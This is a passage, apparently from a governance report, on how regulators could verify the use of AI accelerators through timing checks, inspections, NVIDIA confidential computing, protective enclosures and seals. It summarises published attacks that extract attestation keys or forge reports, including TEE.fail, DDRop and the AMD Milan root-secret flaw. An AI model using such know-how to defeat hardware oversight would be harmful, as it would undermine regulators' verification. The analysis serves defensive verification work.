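An attacker can't predict which location the loop will read next, so altered code has to inspect every read and redirect those that would expose it. The rewriting is meant to catch a different trick, where the attacker runs an altered copy but computes the checksum over the original. The loop also occupies all of the GPU's processing blocks and registers, its fastest memory. A read from the GPU's main memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, so the loop does other checksum arithmetic while it waits.

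If the correct checksum arrives in time, the verifier and the GPU use it to agree on a key. The checksum can serve as a short-lived secret because nobody else has had time to compute it. The GPU then hashes the user's program, the verifier checks the hash, and the program runs at about its normal speed.

In the main test, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds over 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one do-nothing instruction to the checksum loop raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. They estimate that an unaltered GPU would exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time and have to repeat the test. With 10,000 accelerators, that means about 50 repeats per round.

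But that test left out the self-rewriting instructions. To make the A100 load its rewritten instructions, the researchers had to make the loop larger than the GPU's instruction cache. This slowed the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, which left some idle time for an attacker to exploit. Another version got back to full speed, but the host processor needed 8 to 39 minutes to verify one answer. The prototype therefore never combined its full defence with tight timing and a practical verification time. Ivanov and colleagues thought GPU makers could do so, since they know details of the hardware that NVIDIA doesn't publish.

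SAGE also assumes that the verifier is in the same machine as the GPU and knows its exact model and clock speed. It assumes that the SGX enclave, the GPU's driver and the hardware itself are trustworthy, and that no faster GPU is available to do the calculation instead. In a machine with GPUs of different speeds, the verifier therefore starts with the fastest one.

These assumptions suit a customer who fears malicious software on a rented server, but they are harder to accept when the operator is the suspect. The added instruction slowed the loop by only 0.7%, so an operator that ran the GPU 1% faster than the verifier believed could hide the delay. An attack that did anything useful would need more instructions, and hiding them would require a larger increase in speed. SAGE also doesn't prove which GPU ran the check, because any A100 with the same configuration should pass.

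More recent work uses timing for other purposes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences between GPUs to identify them without relying on the manufacturer's keys. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to infer how busy a GPU is in the harder case where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host.

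In one test, the researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, a challenger sent a fresh nonce and asked for a hash that depended on both the nonce and the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had been moved to the server's main memory, and a remote challenger could still detect the difference. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, it pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, and the challenger could detect this from the delay.

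This margin is much larger than SAGE's few milliseconds, but the test is narrower. It can show that something else is occupying the memory, but not which firmware controls the chip. It also takes up three-quarters of the memory on an 80 GB accelerator, which an honest operator would want for its own work. Monfared and colleagues haven't measured how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss cheating, and they describe their measurements as statistical indicators, not proof.

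### An inspector's visit

A valid signature received over a network shows that a genuine chip produced it, but not where that chip is. If an operator secretly moved 2,000 of its 10,000 accelerators to a second site, it could forward the verifier's challenges there and return correctly signed answers. The Trusted Computing Group suggests showing cloud customers verified serial numbers so that they know which physical machine is running their work, but notes that this depends on the operator having accurately reported which machine that should be. An inspector on site can check directly which machines are there.

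*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that seven use on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, an arms control term for visits that another party can demand at short notice. No agreement yet sets out how to inspect AI chips, but existing tools suggest a procedure.

The inspector brings the serial numbers and public keys that the operator filed with its declaration, along with their own computer, cables and reference values. The reference values should come from the manufacturer or an independent laboratory, not the operator.

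The inspector first has to count the accelerators, including spares in boxes and units awaiting repair, and check each one's serial number against the declaration. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, which could reveal that another site has already declared the same number. But serial numbers are easy to copy, so the inspector also has to challenge the chip's key.

The operator takes a server out of service and disconnects it from the network. The inspector then connects their own computer, sends a nonce and checks that the answer matches the key on file for that serial number. SPDM doesn't require a particular kind of connection. DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*, supports it over a server's internal management links and over ordinary network connections. However, an accelerator deep inside a server may have no free socket. If the inspector goes through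 the host or the BMC instead, the operator's software again sits between the inspector and the chip. Moving the accelerator to the inspector's own test machine would avoid this, but it takes longer and risks damage.

The inspector then restarts the server to get fresh measurements and compares them with the reference values. The inspector can also attach a reader to the memory chips that store firmware, including the BMC's, and hash the contents directly. Altered firmware can report a false hash when queried, but it isn't running when the reader copies it.

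Timing tests are also more useful on site. Ivanov and colleagues put the delay between a processor and a GPU in the same machine at about 500 nanoseconds. Their extra instruction added 3.6 milliseconds on average, and delays on a long-distance network can vary by more than that. An inspector with a direct connection wouldn't have to allow for that variation.

An inspector's visit would not rule out all cheating. A chip with a back door in its circuits can pass every test, and so can an altered chip that holds a key extracted from a genuine one. Finding either requires examining the silicon. The operator can also reinstall its own firmware after the inspector leaves, unless seals or cameras would reveal it.

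The main burden is inspectors' time. With eight accelerators in each server, the declared data centre has 1,250 servers. If each takes an hour, ten inspectors working eight-hour days need about 16 days, though checking only a sample would shorten this. The lost computing time matters less because 10,000 chip-hours is about 0.14% of what the data centre offers in a month. Inspectors also see the building's layout and connect equipment to machines that may hold valuable models or state secrets. The operator will want to examine that equipment first, and the inspector will then want to be sure the operator hasn't tampered with it.

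Costs rise further if rules have to cover small data centres. Harack and colleagues plan for this by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and expect automated checks to reduce the inspectors' workload later. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research institute Epoch AI had identified sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using public sources and looking only for large facilities.

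## What can today's AI accelerators attest, and what do they leave out?

Inspectors would need fewer visits if accelerators could prove more about themselves over a network. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to do some of this since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, through confidential computing, a feature used mainly by cloud customers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) described it as the only trusted execution environment for accelerators then coming into use at scale.

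NVIDIA's public documents only outline the system, and most of its firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works. They intercepted the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and compared them with the company's patents.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

An H100 in confidential mode needs a host processor with its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the server's operating system and administrators can't read. The GPU is outside that protected memory, so the virtual machine has to verify that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

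The evidence starts with a unique private key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip at the factory. When the GPU powers on, code in read-only memory checks the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks it too. The security processor then verifies the signature on the next piece of firmware, which comes with the driver, before the GPU's control processor can run it. Once the control processor is ready, it sets up the SPDM session with the driver, and 44 keys for different kinds of traffic are derived from that session.

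A firewall blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading every position in the 16 MB address range used to access them. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values.

The GPU signs its attestation report with a key that it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from this key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the real one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

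The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads signed lists of reference values for those versions from NVIDIA and compares the records with them.

These records cover firmware and settings, not the AI model or the program that trains it. Evidence about the program has to come from the host processor, which signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that a remote relying party checks the processor's statement and the GPU's report together. If the virtual machine later loads another program, neither document will show it unless the virtual machine's own software records it.

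This is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a cloud customer. The virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises it also undermines the GPU's protection. A cloud customer chooses the virtual machine's software and has no reason to attack itself, but in the data centre with 10,000 accelerators, the operator chooses that software. The regulator would therefore have to approve the software in the operator's virtual machine as well as NVIDIA's firmware.

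### What NVIDIA doesn't disclose

Gu and colleagues could not determine which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk names one security processor, while the company's patents name another. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts the whole chip, but an auditor who wants to review the code that signs the reports needs to know which processor runs it.

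NVIDIA also hasn't published what the 1,042 readable registers do, or exactly how one security processor starts the next. Its CUDA user-mode driver, which sends programs and data to the GPU, is closed source, so the researchers could see which keys the driver requests but had to guess how it protects much of what it sends.

The researchers found gaps in the traffic they could inspect. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but leaves queue positions and other bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. A hostile host might use this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signal that tells the driver when the GPU has finished wiping its memory is also unprotected. The researchers reported these gaps to NVIDIA. None of them would let an attacker forge an attestation report, but they show that a GPU can pass attestation and still be open to some interference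 afterwards.

Confidential mode also removes information that a regulator might want. Ansari discusses proposals to measure training with counters that the H100 already has for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. He considers this the cheapest way to do on-chip metering, but the weakest against a determined cheat. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that full confidential mode turns performance counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what a GPU is doing. A mode for software developers turns them back on, but NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that a GPU in that mode will fail attestation. An operator can therefore show a regulator an attested GPU or its performance counters, but not both at once.

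### Who checks the report

NVIDIA offers two ways to check a GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the first, the company's Remote Attestation Service, which receives a signed bundle with the GPU's report and the host processor's measurements. The second is a local verifier, a program that normally runs inside the confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has published its code, so outsiders can inspect how it determines the result.

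The local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the root certificate, the revocation service and the reference values. Both verifiers would therefore accept faulty or malicious firmware if NVIDIA had approved it. A regulator that runs its own verifier can set its own policy, for example by rejecting a firmware version that NVIDIA still allows. But it can't calculate the reference values itself without the firmware's source code.

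The regulator would also have to decide how often to check. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to the GPU's work after that. In its release notes, however, NVIDIA recommends regular attestation. Regular checks could reveal that an operator had restarted a server with different settings partway through a training run.

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that confidential computing is meant to stop, and neither verifier makes up for this limit in the design.

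### Can several GPUs work in confidential mode?

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper servers lets one confidential virtual machine control eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support work on several GPUs, but NVIDIA had already released Protected PCIe by then. He took the outdated claim from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

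Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the host processor and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA made this choice for speed. Anyone who can tap NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, may be able to read or alter the data. All eight GPUs could then pass attestation while working on corrupted data.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA's documents were inconsistent for a while about whether customers could use them. In August 2025, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described hardware support for encrypted links among up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the software release notes from the same month limited each virtual machine to a single B200. A user later confirmed on NVIDIA's developer forum (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*) that eight-GPU B200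 systems worked with driver version 590.

Multi-GPU confidential computing works today within one server. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run and trained large models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink, in a server with Intel processors. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in the server | Up to eight |
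| Traffic between host processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | Sources unclear |

On the last row, Chrapek and colleagues state that the H100 doesn't encrypt its high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package, and that Blackwell's B100 does. They had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of where encryption happens omits memory. NVIDIA's release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips are outside the GPU's package. A regulator that needs encrypted memory on a B200 should ask NVIDIA for a clear statement, and preferably for a test.

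### What it costs

If confidential mode makes an accelerator much slower, operators will resist rules that require it. The published measurements vary widely:

| Hardware | Model and task | Source | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 NVL | Llama2 7B, generating text | Chrapek and colleagues | 4.4–7.5% less output |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, generating text | NVIDIA | 1.0–7.5% less output |
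| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | 1.5% less output |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | 2.8–3.6% less output |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | 14.4% less output |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% less output |
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 13% more time |
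| Eight B200s | Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | 24% more time |

The long answers had 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) and the short ones had 256. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table shows performance that high in only two of 14 settings. The average loss across all 14 is just under 4%.

Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two causes. The first is that every instruction to start a piece of work on the GPU has to pass through an encrypted channel, which takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. When they ran a model with nine billion parameters, the software sent about 185 such instructions for each step of text generation, adding around 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay.

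The 34–39% loss also comes mainly from software. After each token, the host has to read the result back from the GPU, and in confidential mode the unmodified program made the GPU wait during each read. The researchers moved the reading to a separate thread and made some smaller changes. In a test of a different model on one B200, these changes reduced the loss to between zero and 0.6% for most loads, though it reached 6.5% for one combination of long inputs and outputs.

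The other cause is NVLink encryption, which better software can't remove. It slows collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine their results, by about 10%. These operations happen constantly in training, the work that most compute rules cover. If the 13% figure applied to all 10,000 accelerators, a 30-day training run would take about 34 days, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

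The two Blackwell tests come from companies with an interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid published their paper through the company Confidential.ai. Both tests compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same machine, so the differences are fairly reliable. But they measured only speed, not whether the protection works or how long attestation takes.

### Other manufacturers' accelerators

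These measurements and security studies cover NVIDIA's GPUs, so they can't support the same claims about Google's TPUs, AMD's Instinct accelerators or Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series. A manufacturer's reputation for a related product is also weak evidence about its accelerators. For example, Ansari notes that attestation under AMD's SEV-SNP applies mainly to the host processor. A valid SEV-SNP report therefore doesn't show what firmware an AMD accelerator in the same server is running.

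Researchers have designed confidential computing for other kinds of accelerator. Gu and colleagues mention work on neural processing units and on IPUs, the AI processors made by the British company Graphcore, and observe that researchers can usually customise such hardware more freely than NVIDIA's GPUs. These designs show that confidential computing can work on these accelerators, but a regulator needs evidence about the products installed in data centres.

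For a remote check to cover a type of accelerator on the operator's declaration, every chip would need a unique key, and the type would need a certificate chain, a documented report format and reference values for each approved firmware version. Someone outside the company should also have tested the system. If the operator had 8,000 GPUs that met these conditions and 2,000 accelerators that didn't, a remote check could cover only the 8,000 GPUs, and inspectors would have to check the rest on site.

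An open root of trust could make this more uniform. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design that manufacturers can build into their own processors and accelerators. Outsiders could then review one shared set of code instead of a secret one from each company. Ansari names Caliptra as a possible basis for future hardware called the "guarantee processor", a proposed extra chip that would monitor an accelerator's instructions and data.

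A company's support for Caliptra doesn't show that a particular chip contains it. The H100 start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues describe relies on NVIDIA's own security processors and, on some boards, the Microchip controller. A verifier would need documents for the exact chip model and version confirming that the chip contains Caliptra and uses it to sign the evidence. Even then, an open design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match it.

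### From one server to a whole cluster

If all 1,250 servers in the declared data centre ran in confidential mode, a verifier could receive 1,250 valid sets of evidence. It could be confident about each server's GPUs and firmware, and could spot an operator that counted the same GPU twice, since every GPU has its own key. But it would still know little about the data centre as a whole.

Suppose the operator reports that it used 500 servers to train one model and the other 750 to answer customers' questions. All 1,250 sets of evidence would look the same if it had used every server for training. The evidence identifies the GPUs in each server, but it doesn't describe the cables and switches between servers or show which servers exchanged data during a run. Undeclared servers would also go undetected, because they would never receive a challenge.

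The software in the confidential virtual machines could close part of this gap. Before joining a training run, each virtual machine could check the attestation of the others and refuse to share encryption keys with any that failed. It could then sign a list of the GPUs that took part. A server without the keys couldn't read the run's traffic, so the operator would struggle to add one secretly. The regulator would have to approve this software, and the operator could still carry out unlisted runs with different software.

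Confidential mode also slows connections between servers. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly into or out of a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel through the host processor at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100s in the cloud, compared with 40 without confidential mode. Training a model across hundreds of servers requires moving data between them continually, so the slowdown could be much larger than the 13% measured inside a single server.

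A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), should help. It lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU or network card into its protected area after checking the device's identity and firmware. The device can then read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted connection. The processor, GPU and network card must all support it. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support for the necessary encryption and device checks in February 2026, but that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used the older, slower method on both Hopper and Blackwell.

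NVIDIA is also making the protected unit larger. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, as a single security domain. VentureBeat reports that the system, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection in the rack. These are product claims, and independent measurements so far cover no more than eight GPUs. If the claims hold up, 10,000 GPUs would form 139 protected racks instead of 1,250 protected eight-GPU servers. The verifier would have fewer units to check together, but would still need evidence about how they were connected.

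Mixed hardware is harder to verify. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed verification across disaggregated and mixed hardware as unsolved. In a disaggregated system, the processors, accelerators and memory for one job may be in separate boxes, and the operator can combine them differently for the next job. Progress since then has mostly been within a single server or rack of NVIDIA GPUs. Even there, a verifier has to trust two manufacturers, because the GPU's certificates lead to NVIDIA and the processor's to Intel or AMD. Each new type of accelerator or network card can add another certificate chain and another set of reference values. A single unattested card between two attested servers may let an operator redirect the traffic.

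## Can attestation be trusted when the operator can open the machine?

Most of the proofs in the last section come from machines in the operator's own building, but the manufacturers designed those machines with an attacker other than the operator in mind. According to Georgia Tech's research summary *TEE.fail*, a trusted execution environment is supposed to protect data even from attackers who fully control the system's software. Such attackers include a hacker who breaks into a server over the internet and a cloud company's administrator who works only through software. A regulator checking the 10,000 declared accelerators may instead distrust the company that owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any server.

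Intel and AMD deliberately exclude physical attacks from what their security features are meant to stop. After researchers reported such an attack on server memory in October 2025, AMD planned no fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the reason that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and Ansari cites a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from them.

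These exclusions make sense for a cloud customer, because a cloud provider caught tampering with its own servers would probably lose more in reputation than it gained. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence that the server is somewhere safe from such attacks. Memory encryption protects against some physical attacks, such as removing memory modules to read them later, but the manufacturers exclude attacks that use equipment attached to a running server. KU Leuven (2025) warned that maintenance staff with access to a motherboard could carry out an earlier attack of this kind without leaving a trace.

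### Four findings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since shown that several assurances fail, some of them at low cost:

- According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail research of October 2025 showed that Intel's and AMD's TEEs can't keep their secret keys, including attestation keys, from someone with physical access to the server; Rezabek and colleagues put the cost at under $1,000, and both manufacturers called the attack out of scope.
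- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, showed in September that Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines can't be sure their memory is up to date, and that an attacker can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX; SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that this takes control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200, and that both manufacturers consider it outside their threat models.
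- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that AMD's EPYC Milan processors don't protect the root secret behind their attestation keys from someone with full control of the server's software, even without physical access or special equipment; AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved, asked for an embargo until 12 May and issued a security brief.
- Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine elsewhere, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026); an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is now building formal verification into its standards.

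The Milan finding is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the physical access that AMD excludes from its threat model. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, so it doesn't show that newer ones have the same flaw. The Dresden team tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and SC Media reports that none of them prevented the diversion.

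All four findings concern the host processor or the connection to it, but they affect accelerators too. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could use the keys extracted in TEE.fail to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing. Evidence about which program is running comes from the host. If someone forges that evidence, the GPU may run a program the regulator has never seen while still correctly reporting approved firmware.

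### What a valid signature proves after a leak

Suppose the verifier sends a fresh nonce to one of the 1,250 servers in the declared data centre and receives a correctly signed report, but the server's key may have leaked. The signature still proves that someone with access to the key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but not that the processor produced the report, that the measurements are true or even that the server exists.

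The damage from a leaked key depends on which keys the verifier accepts. If it accepts every key that the manufacturer has certified, an operator could use one leaked key to vouch for any number of servers. If it accepts only the keys filed with the declaration, a leaked key can stand in for just one server. An operator that wanted to falsify attestation for the whole data centre would need to extract a key from every server. This would take time and labour, but the operator already has access to the servers because it owns them.

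A leaked key also casts doubt on older reports. A report the verifier received before the leak is still good evidence, but the verifier may not know when the leak happened. An operator that has had a server for two years could have extracted its key at any time since delivery. If an inspector sealed the server on arrival and finds the seal intact, physical extraction is much less likely and the reports regain most of their value. Software extraction remains possible because it doesn't require opening the server.

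### Memory that can tell old data from new

Encryption stops an outsider from reading memory, but doesn't by itself reveal whether someone has changed it. To detect changes, a processor can use a secret key to compute a short authentication code for each block of data, and store the code with the block. If someone alters the block, the code no longer matches. Recent Intel server processors offer a mode that does this. However, an old block with its old code still passes the check, because the pair was valid when the processor wrote it. Protection against this reuse of old data is called freshness. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from reaching the page, the reader finds the old line and has no reason to doubt it.

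For freshness, the processor also has to count how many times it has written to each block and include the count in the code. In simplified form:

code = HMAC(key, address || counter || data)

An old block then fails verification because its counter is out of date. An attacker could also restore the old counter, so the processor arranges the counters in a tree. Each level authenticates the one below, and the top stays inside the chip, where the attacker can't replace it.

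Intel's original SGX did this for a protected area of about 128 MB. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each level, the tree needs seven levels to cover 128 MB and 12 to cover a terabyte. The processor may have to check several levels for a single read, which takes time and memory bandwidth. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the later server version of SGX don't provide freshness, so that they can handle large cloud workloads.

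Memory encryption is widely deployed on servers, but freshness for a server's whole memory isn't available on these three systems. SC Media reports that a simple software patch can't add it. The operator would need new host processors but could keep its accelerators. Because the protection would be in the processor, technicians could still replace faulty memory modules as usual.

### Replacing a leaked key

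A verifier can revoke a leaked key if it knows about the leak. It can reasonably expect to find out when a researcher or a criminal breaks into someone else's machine, but an operator that extracts keys from its own servers won't report it.

Replacement keys help when an update can fix the flaw behind the leak. AMD's older SEV system signed reports with a key that never changed, so a stolen key remained useful after any update. SEV-SNP, like DICE, gives corrected firmware a new key, but the key depends on a security version number from 0 to 255 instead of a hash of the code. In simplified form, the chip starts from its root secret and calculates:

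secret for version 255 = root secret

secret for version *n* − 1 = H(secret for version *n*)

The chip's read-only start-up code should release only the secret for the current version. If the secret for version 9 leaks, an attacker can hash it repeatedly to get the secrets for versions 8, 7 and so on, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 10.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret itself. Anyone who has it can hash it 245 times to get the secret for version 10, and can derive the secret for every future version in the same way. An update therefore can't secure a processor whose root secret has been extracted, and the verifier has to reject that processor. If all 1,250 servers had two affected processors each, the operator would have to replace all 2,500 before attestation could support its claims again.

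New keys also do little against the physical attacks, because an operator could extract the new key in the same way as the old one. The verifier would need either hardware that blocks these attacks or evidence that nobody has had the chance to carry them out.

### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues try to provide that evidence by showing whose building a server is in. Their design, called Data Center Execution Assurance, combines the processor's attestation report with a report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. For a customer that rents a whole physical server, it works like this:

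1. As the server starts, Intel's measured-launch technology records hashes of the firmware, the operating system kernel and a virtual TPM (a software version of the chip) in the server's physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM locks the virtual TPM's signing key to these hashes, so other software can't use the key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation report, which traces back to Intel.
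4. The verifier requests both reports with a fresh nonce. It checks that they match and that the provider certified the physical TPM.

If the operator runs the virtual machine on a server on its own premises but submits TPM reports from a cloud server, the virtual machine's report and the TPM report won't match. A simpler version covers ordinary cloud virtual machines, where the provider runs the virtual TPM. The verifier compares the start-up measurements that appear in both reports, but the result depends more on the provider running its systems honestly.

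Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype, Proof of Cloud, on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. They formally prove that it works even if all the host's software is malicious. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that the design needs for measurements after launch. Arm's equivalent system has them, but the researchers knew of no commodity hardware that supports it. The prototype covers only the host processor, so the software in the virtual machine would have to check the accelerators and include them in its report.

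The design doesn't prevent physical attacks. It assumes the cloud provider won't allow them because it cares about its reputation. A regulator might accept that assumption if an AI company rents its 10,000 accelerators from a large cloud provider. But an operator that owns the building would be certifying its own TPMs, so the proof would be little more trustworthy than the operator's own assurance.

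An inspectorate could issue the certificates instead. Rezabek and colleagues require an issuer that can vouch for both the TPM and the physical security of the platform, and an inspector who has examined the servers could do this. But the certificate would stay valid after the inspector left, so something else would have to show that nobody opened or moved the servers afterwards. A repair that replaced the TPM would require a new certificate. The design also assumes that keys are erased before hardware leaves the trusted building, so the inspectorate would need to supervise disposal.

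### Enclosures that react

A protective enclosure puts a barrier around the hardware and checks whether anyone has broken through it. *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) discusses enclosures around anything from one chip to a whole rack (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In a common design, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and a sensor continuously measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills the mesh. Other sensors detect radiation, voltage changes, laser light or unusual temperatures, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off.

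How the enclosure responds to tampering depends on its purpose. To protect confidential data, it erases the secret keys. It can also send a regular signal that all is well, so that inspectors know to investigate if the signal stops. To prevent future misuse, it has to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can bypass the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a surge of stored electricity, or with tiny built-in switches that can't be reopened once the enclosure closes them. A more experimental idea is to burn out critical parts with a reactive material on the chip's surface.

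An enclosure can also work without a battery if its mesh provides the device's secret key. Small manufacturing differences give every mesh slightly different electrical properties, and the device calculates the key from these whenever it needs to sign something. If someone damages the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer recreate the key. Engineers normally build such features, called physically unclonable functions, into chips, but Petrie and Aarne propose applying them to enclosures. Producing the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

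Enclosures that respond to tampering have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost is hard to estimate.

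Accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single B200. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both has to let air or liquid through without giving an intruder a way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path through it. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

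False alarms would also be expensive. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and one enclosure in a thousand wrongly detected an intrusion each year, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would lose ten working ones annually.

### Seals, cameras and entrances

Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne note that the largest possible enclosure is the data centre itself. At that scale, monitoring can rely on methods that arms inspectors already use.

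A seal with a random pattern is cheap and hard to copy. An inspector might cover the screws of a server with glitter in clear adhesive and photograph the pattern. Nobody can easily put thousands of flecks back in the same positions, so a later photograph will show whether someone has opened and resealed the server. Harack and colleagues mention glitter and photographs as a possible way to identify individual chips in a registry that inspectors update only occasionally. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, but they consider it much harder to defeat the seals on a large share of the accelerators in a data centre without being noticed.

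Most data centres already have cameras, which can show who broke a seal and when. The seal alone can't show either. Harack and colleagues propose adding infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors, which the operator and verifier would install and monitor together. An intruder who fools the cameras would still have to avoid shaking the rack or making an unexpected noise. If each sensor signs its data with its own key, the intruder has to defeat several separate systems, because any one of them could reveal the intrusion.

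Most of these sensors can detect someone opening a server but can't reveal what its chips are computing, so a secretive operator is more likely to accept them. Power meters need more care because, according to research cited by Harack and colleagues, 1,000 power readings a second can leak data from a GPU even in confidential mode. A verifier should therefore receive only totals over longer periods. A precisely timed recording of a loud noise could also help someone locate a secret military site.

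Camera surveillance is easier if all people and equipment pass through a few monitored doors, where inspectors can check what arrives and leaves against the inventory. Arms control inspectors have long monitored entrances this way. The method is better at catching a stolen rack than a small circuit board in a technician's pocket, and Harack and colleagues warn that such devices are becoming easier to smuggle in as they shrink.

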